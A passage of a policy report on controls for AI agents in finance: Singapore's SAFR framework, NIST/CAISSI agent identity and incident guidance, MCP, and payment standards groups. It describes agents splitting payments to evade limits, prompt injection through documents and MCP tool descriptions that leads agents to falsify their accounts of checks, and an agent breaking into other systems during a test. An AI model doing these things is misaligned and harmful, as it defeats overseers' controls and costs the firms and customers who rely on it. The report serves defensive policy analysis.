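The agent might instead split the S$40,000 into two payments of S$20,000. It could do this without any malicious intent, just by finding that smaller payments go through as it tries to finish its task. A limit on each payment would allow both. A second limit of S$25,000 a day for each supplier would catch the split, because only S$5,000 would remain after the first payment. SAFR allows a rule like this, but the company has to think of it and then connect it to the engine. Knight Capital missed the second step with its own account limit.

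### What the checkpoint can miss

The hardest case is a harmful action that follows all the rules. Suppose a criminal poses as an approved supplier, persuades the company to update the supplier's bank details and then sends a fake invoice for S$24,000. The agent is genuine, the supplier is on the list, the amount is below the limit and the account number matches the company's records, so the payment goes through. If the criminal does this with ten suppliers, the company loses S$240,000 without a single escalation. Open banking has the same weakness when a fraudster talks a customer into approving a payment. A check for unusual behavior might flag the new account number, but it needs a good record of normal behavior.

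The envelope may also be false. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, and the agent may then report checks that it never made. According to Boksic, SAFR acknowledges that a skilled attacker can produce an internally consistent false account. The log would preserve that account unaltered, just as a FIX checksum confirms an order for a thousand times too many shares. Boksic recommends a separate record of the agent's traffic, which is what Treblle sells. The advice is still sound, because a bank should not rely on an agent's own account of its behavior if it can observe the behavior directly.

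An agent could also get around the checkpoint through an unsecured connection. A register of agents is little use if requests are accepted without being checked against it. Boksic reports that 47% of APIs, the connections through which programs send each other requests, accept requests without checking who sent them. That figure comes from a vendor, not from a survey of Singapore's banks, where the share may be much lower.

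Finally, a checkpoint at one firm cannot detect what agents at other firms are doing. If 500 companies' agents read the same bad news about a bank and each moves S$2 million out of it, the bank loses S$1 billion of deposits, even though each transfer could be within its agent's mandate. Preventing that kind of run is a job for the bank's supervisor, which SAFR's design does not replace.

### Trials without published error rates

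Industry participants have tested SAFR in three areas, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). In payments and treasury operations, agents carried out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they reviewed documents and wrote structured assessments for compliance checks. In client engagement, they prepared background information and draft material for staff to use.

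The payment trials are the most relevant to safety because the agents could move money. In the other two areas, the agents mainly produced documents for people to use, so a bad result was less likely to cause immediate harm.

Rajah & Tann's summary credits the trials with more efficient payments and more consistent reviews, without giving numbers. Neither the summary nor Xinhua reports how many actions the agents proposed, how many mistakes the checkpoint stopped or missed, or how the same agents performed without the checkpoint. The trials show that companies can fit the design to real tasks, but do not yet show that it prevents losses.

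A better test would be fairly easy to run. Suppose a bank sends 10,000 proposed payments through the checkpoint, 100 of which its own testers have made harmful. The checkpoint stops 90 of the harmful payments, but also 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 495. Staff then have to review

90 + 495 = 585 payments,

of which only about 15% are harmful. At three minutes each, the reviews take 29 hours. If that is a normal day's work, the bank needs about four people to do it, and they will get used to clicking "approve". The bank should also run the same payments through a plain spending limit. If the limit alone stops 85 of the 100, the rest of the system adds little.

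In November, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, described some lessons from SAFR's first phase (Goh, 2026, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). Chia said that agents need enough freedom to be useful, within clear limits. Firms must establish who an agent is and what authority it has, and its instructions should state which actions it may take and on what conditions. Agents with more discretion need stronger controls. This advice is sensible, but a careful bank could have written most of it before the trials.

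### The eight companies and everyone else

The eight companies behind SAFR are Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. They include three banks, an insurer and two card networks, and none is a small local firm. It is reasonable to ask them for technical advice because they handle so many payments, but they also have their own interests. For example, Mastercard and Visa both offer payment services for AI agents, so they could gain or lose from how banks decide which agents to trust.

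SAFR's costs probably matter more than its membership. A firm needs a register of agents, a rulebook that software can read, and a complete log, and the cost of building these depends only partly on how much the firm uses them. Suppose the system costs S$2 million. That is 2 cents per payment for a large bank whose agents make 100 million payments over the system's lifetime, but S$10 per payment for a small payment company whose agents make 200,000. Boksic warns that a firm without good monitoring could face an 18-month infrastructure project.

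Small firms may be able to buy a system instead. In May 2026, the US banking software company Fiserv launched agentOS, which combines human approval, audit trails and a switch for shutting agents down. PYMNTS reported that six banks helped build it and two institutions were testing it. A product like this spreads the fixed cost over many customers but makes them dependent on the supplier.

Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reports that MAS invited other interested firms to join the BuildFin.ai work group for later versions. Charltons Quantum urges them to accept, arguing that such frameworks are "shaped by those in the room". That is good advice for a company with staff to spare, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to send one to meetings.

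Large firms will also have a formal role in the Future of Finance Institute, which MAS set up in 2026 to help the industry adopt new technology. The institute will support SAFR's next trials. Its board is to include MAS, major financial institutions, technology firms and academics, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation*. MAS could easily add a seat for small firms. There is no sign so far that SAFR has kept anyone out of the market, partly because it is voluntary.

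### What binds the banks?

SAFR is not binding. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate that either will follow. When MAS answered a parliamentary question in August about whether SAFR could become mandatory, it made no commitment and gave no timetable, Fintech News Singapore reports.

MAS also has a separate document with more force, its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. Issued on October 7, 2026, they apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, including agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms should make particular people accountable for AI risks, manage those risks from a system's development to its retirement, and control the risks of AI that they get from other companies. They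 may do this in proportion to the risks they face, which should help small firms. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or operates, so it would be accountable for a checkpoint it gets from a supplier.

Firms have until October 7, 2027 to meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until October 7, 2028 to meet those on staff skills and on controls throughout an AI system's life cycle. A checkpoint for agents seems to fall mostly under the 2028 deadline. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*).

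Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider it when judging how risky a firm is. The guidelines therefore put moderate legal pressure on firms to manage AI well in general, but only weak pressure on them to use SAFR. The clearest link between the guidelines and SAFR is the August reply, in which MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, presented the MindForge toolkit as a way to apply the guidelines and SAFR as one possible approach to managing agents' actions. A bank could use SAFR to show an examiner that its agents are under control, but it could also use another approach.

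Although SAFR is voluntary, Charltons Quantum expects inspectors to ask firms about it. It points out that MAS's earlier principles and methods for AI, from 2018 and 2019, also started as voluntary work with industry and now frame MAS's discussions with the firms it supervises. Some suppliers already write as if SAFR were binding. Affinidi, which sells a gateway for agents, tells customers that runtime controls are "the regulatory requirement", although SAFR states that it is not one.

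The wider government has also been cautious. In August, a member of Parliament asked whether Singapore would replace voluntary rules with mandatory ones for agents whose mistakes could have serious consequences. The digital ministry replied by referring developers to the voluntary framework for AI agents it had released in January (MDDI (2026)). By October it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

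### "Know your agent"

A bank can register its own agents and decide what they may do, but it has much less control over agents that customers bring from other companies. Chia warned consumers on November 19 not to give such agents their bank login details, because there are too few safeguards to keep the agents within their instructions. As with screen scraping, the bank cannot tell whether the customer has authorized the agent or what the agent is supposed to do.

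MAS proposes a common "know your agent" protocol, which it will develop in SAFR's next phase. Goh reports that banks will use the protocol to identify an agent and learn whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank can then set terms for the agent and give it a separate, secure channel. In the United States, NIST is also working on agent identity.

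Most of this information is fairly easy to check. For example, a bank can verify a customer's digital signature on a mandate. An agent's reliability is much harder to check. Evidence from the agent's developer is only an attestation, and the developer has an incentive to overstate reliability. Outside tests would be better evidence. In October, Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a testing guide and introduced accreditation for testers, which could help banks decide whose results to trust. Accreditation will have little effect on the least careful developers unless banks require tests.

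The protocol could also affect competition. British banks have to give access to any company that the FCA has authorized for open banking. Under MAS's plan, each financial institution would decide what an agent may do, so a bank that offers its own agent could set worse terms for a competitor's. It could often justify this, because an unfamiliar agent from a small company may be riskier. MAS could reduce the problem by requiring banks to publish their terms and apply them equally to agents with the same test results.

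MAS and the Future of Finance Institute will also set up a sandbox for agents that use programmable money. In one set of trials, an agent will watch a company's cash and upcoming bills, decide when to move funds, and pay with tokenized deposits (bank deposits in the form of digital tokens). The company will set the agent's mandate, and the bank will set the controls and decide the terms for accepting each instruction. In the other set, customers' agents will make payments with tokenized deposits or stablecoins after the bank or payment company checks the agent's identity and authority.

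If MAS publishes the results, these trials could supply the error rates missing from the first phase. They will also raise the question, which Chia asked in November and left open, of who pays when an agent makes a mistake or exceeds its instructions. SAFR's log can show what the agent did and which rule allowed it, but not who should bear the loss. Making customers bear it would give banks less reason to pay for good checkpoints, while making banks bear it would give them a strong reason to refuse agents from companies they do not know.

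## American agent standards: NIST and company-run groups

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the main American body working on standards for AI agents, cannot require anyone to follow them. It brings companies together, tests AI models and publishes guidance, but it does not license, inspect or fine companies. Singapore's SAFR is also voluntary, but the regulator behind it supervises the banks that might use it. NIST has no comparable authority over AI developers. Several company-run groups are also writing agent standards, often faster than NIST.

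### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

In February 2024 NIST launched a consortium to support its new US AI Safety Institute. It began with more than 200 members, including most of the leading American AI developers, along with universities, banks and non-profit groups. Membership later passed 280 organizations, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*.

Such a large group can tell NIST a lot about what companies do, but its effect on safety is hard to trace. NIST staff wrote the institute's voluntary guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models, which reached a second public draft in January 2025.

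In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. The consortium continued, and NIST now describes its focus as AI innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Better measurement can help safety, since a limit is hard to enforce without a reliable test. But wider adoption is a different goal from safety, because a product can spread quickly without being safe.

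The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by September 30, 2026, the day after President Trump signed his accord on "super intelligence" with six companies.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as the industry's main government contact for testing. The center helps companies develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary testing agreements with developers, and concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works toward US dominance of international standards. These commercial goals give the center less reason to propose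 safeguards that would cost American developers money.

The center can test a model without its developer's cooperation if the weights are public, and it has published assessments of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. To test an unreleased American model, it normally needs the developer's consent.

### What NIST has published on agents

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 so that people would adopt agents with confidence, and so that agents would work securely on their users' behalf and be able to work with one another. The initiative's work on agent identity has so far produced questions and advice, but no specification that a developer's agent could be tested against.

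In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how companies identify their agents, which standards they use and where those standards fall short. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. Anyone could reply, so small companies could take part without paying for a seat. But companies with policy staff can more easily write detailed responses, and NIST's staff decide what to do with the answers.

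Two posts on agent identity followed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, draws on these comments and on meetings with industry. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27, covers design principles. In October, NIST also published guidance on agents that misbehave, written with two security agencies.

| Publication in 2026 | What it asks of companies | Who shaped it | What requires it |
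|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, February | Answers to questions about agent identity | NIST staff | Nothing |
| Identity posts, August and October | Separate identities and narrow permissions for agents | NIST staff, after public comments | Nothing |
| Guidance on incidents, October | Ten practices, from preparation to public reporting | NIST and two security agencies | Nothing |

Federal purchasing could change the last column. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to help evaluate AI products for USAi, a federal platform. The agreement does not make the agent guidance a condition of sale, but a future contract could.

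Defense contracts are a precedent for making NIST's advice a minimum requirement, though someone still has to check compliance. Since the end of 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security publication. At first, contractors mostly attested to their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place, and the department then developed a program of outside assessments.

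### Delegated authority

Many people let an agent act for them by giving it their password. OpenID Foundation (2026) explains that the main problem with this is that the company's records cannot show whether the user or the agent did something. The paper is a response to NIST from the body behind the security standard used in British open banking. Members of the foundation's group reported that private equity firms had deployed assistants that logged in to document and email systems.

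Delegated authority solves this by giving the agent its own identity and limited permission from the user. For example, Ana, an office manager, might want an agent to order up to $80 of printer paper from one supplier.

If the agent has Ana's password, it can order anything she can and perhaps open the payroll. If $5,000 goes missing, the log shows only that "Ana" spent it.

With delegated authority, Ana's company registers the agent under the agent's own name. Ana approves the order, and the company's login system gives the agent a token stating that it acts for Ana, may spend up to $80 with that supplier, and must finish within an hour. The purchasing system checks these limits and refuses a payment of $81. If the agent tries to open the payroll, the system refuses that too, and the log records the agent's name as well as Ana's.

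If the agent asks a second agent to compare prices, the second agent should receive a narrower token that lets it read the supplier's price list but not buy anything. NIST points to a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that would help reduce permissions this way at each step.

NIST also recommends tying the token to a secret key that the agent holds, as in British open banking, so that a thief cannot use a stolen token.

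Most of the necessary technology already exists. NIST's project would adapt existing identity standards instead of creating new ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. This should help small companies, because open standards such as OAuth are free to use and many cloud services already support them.

Consumers are harder to protect because shops and banks do not control the agents their customers use. FIDO, the login standards group, is working on ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. NIST adds that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

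Asking the user to approve every step is a weak substitute, because people stop reading frequent requests. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding a victim's phone with login requests. A better design would ask Ana once for a clear, narrow permission and interrupt her again only for something unusual.

Like SAFR's checkpoint, a narrow token can still let through a harmful action that follows all the rules. Commenters on the August post raised the related problem that an agent can change tools or pass on its task after the user has approved it. Each later step may be permitted even if the user would not have agreed to the result. Some of these commenters sell competing identity systems, but their objection is sound.

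### When agents exceed their instructions

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with agents that go beyond what their operators asked. The NSA is the US signals intelligence agency, and CISA is the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also suit companies that deploy such agents.

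The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. For example, an agent told to find weaknesses in one computer might break into another. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do this to separate an agent's own misbehavior from an attack, a distinction that is useful for research but matters much less to a bank customer who has lost money. A company that counted only control incidents would miss many of the failures most likely to affect payments.

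Several of the practices are quite specific. A developer should:

- give the agent access only to what its task needs
- limit its network connections, where possible, to a list of approved addresses and send them through a monitored gateway
- build a way to stop it quickly
- test these controls before relying on them

The agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption is realistic, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Restricting an agent to a list of approved addresses could contain it even if it ignores a written instruction to stay inside the test, as long as the list has no gaps.

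The guidance also asks each developer to score the severity of incidents, but leaves a common scoring system for future work. Two companies could therefore give the same event different scores, and one might report it while the other did not. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness, since developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Under NIST's guidance, developers should respond to an incident by coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this leaves victims exposed. Developers should also create a way for outsiders to report incidents, but the guidance is voluntary, so a company whose systems an agent has damaged cannot use it to demand records or compensation. The objection is therefore to the lack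 of a law, which NIST has no power to pass.

NIST has invited developers, incident responders, academics and others to a workshop on AI incidents that will inform future guidelines. The current guidance could become more important if the auditors that six AI companies must hire by December 31 use it, since its practices are more concrete than a general promise of good internal controls.

### The Model Context Protocol

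The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread much faster than NIST's advice. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications to tools such as email, databases and calendars. If ten applications each use the same 50 tools, MCP reduces the pieces of connecting software needed from 500 (one for each pair) to 60 (one for each application and each tool).

An application first requests a list of available actions from a tool's MCP server. The list describes each action and the information it needs. The AI model reads the descriptions and chooses an action, the application sends the request, and the server returns the result.

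The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an interoperability standard, and it creates a new way to attack agents. The model reads whatever the server's owner has written, so a dishonest owner can hide instructions in a tool's description. A server can also follow the format and still do harm. In September 2025, researchers at Koi Security found that an unofficial MCP server for sending email was secretly copying every message to an outside address.

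MCP includes some safety rules. NIST notes that MCP warns against using its feature for questioning users to collect sensitive information, because an agent that obtained a password this way could impersonate its user. The versions published in 2025 also included access rules based on OAuth, but made them optional. That year the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers. More than half relied on long-lived keys or similar fixed credentials, which NIST advises against, and fewer than a tenth used OAuth. Astrix sells tools for managing such credentials, and the figures are about a year old, but they suggest that developers adopted MCP much more readily than its access rules.

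In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly.

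The foundation's top tier of founding members also included Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Members pay dues, and a governing board controls the budget and decides which projects to accept. Each project's maintainers, the programmers who manage its text and code, make the technical decisions. Paying higher dues therefore does not formally buy a vote on MCP's content, although MCP's lead maintainers came from Anthropic.

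MCP, like FIX, is free for anyone to use, so a start-up without a seat can still connect its product to thousands of tools. MCP is therefore more likely to help new companies than to entrench old ones. The maintainers could make the access rules compulsory, but nobody would have to inspect the servers, and a developer could keep running an old version.

Companies can also organize quickly around security. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* on March 20, 2026. NIST was still collecting comments on its concept paper then and would not publish its first identity post for another five months. The coalition's speed helps developers who need advice now, but its paper is no more binding than NIST's.

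### Payment companies and banks

In August 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Rain, a stablecoin technology company, formed the Agentic Payments Alliance with about two dozen firms. According to Adams (2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*), they want to standardize authorization and other risk management for purchases by AI agents. This work is closer to safety than MCP is, because authorization determines whether a payment goes through.

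The card networks also have a stronger commercial reason to care about safety than most software companies. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, so most of the loss from fraud falls on banks and shops. They would have good reason to avoid a network with a lot of fraud. The networks can also write a standard into the contracts that banks and shops must accept to use their cards, which could bind companies that would ignore a voluntary guideline.

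That power could also entrench the networks. A rule about which agents are trustworthy can keep out a new payment company even if an open message format lets it connect. If the alliance required an expensive certificate, a small developer might have to give up card payments or sell through a larger company. Free tests, an independent appeal, and votes for small developers and shops, with fees they can afford, would reduce this risk.

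Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, reports that a month later, in September, Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published principles for purchases by agents, when payment companies were already pressing ahead. Principles are quicker to agree on than technical standards because they leave the difficult choices open. For example, banks can easily agree that customers should control their agents, but it is harder to agree that every bank must refuse a payment above the limit the customer has signed, and harder still to decide who pays if a bank fails to refuse it.

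American law does not clearly answer that last question. A customer who gives another person access to a bank account is generally responsible for that person's electronic transfers until the customer tells the bank to stop them. It is uncertain how this rule applies to software. If it covers agents, a customer who shares a password with one could bear the loss from its mistake.
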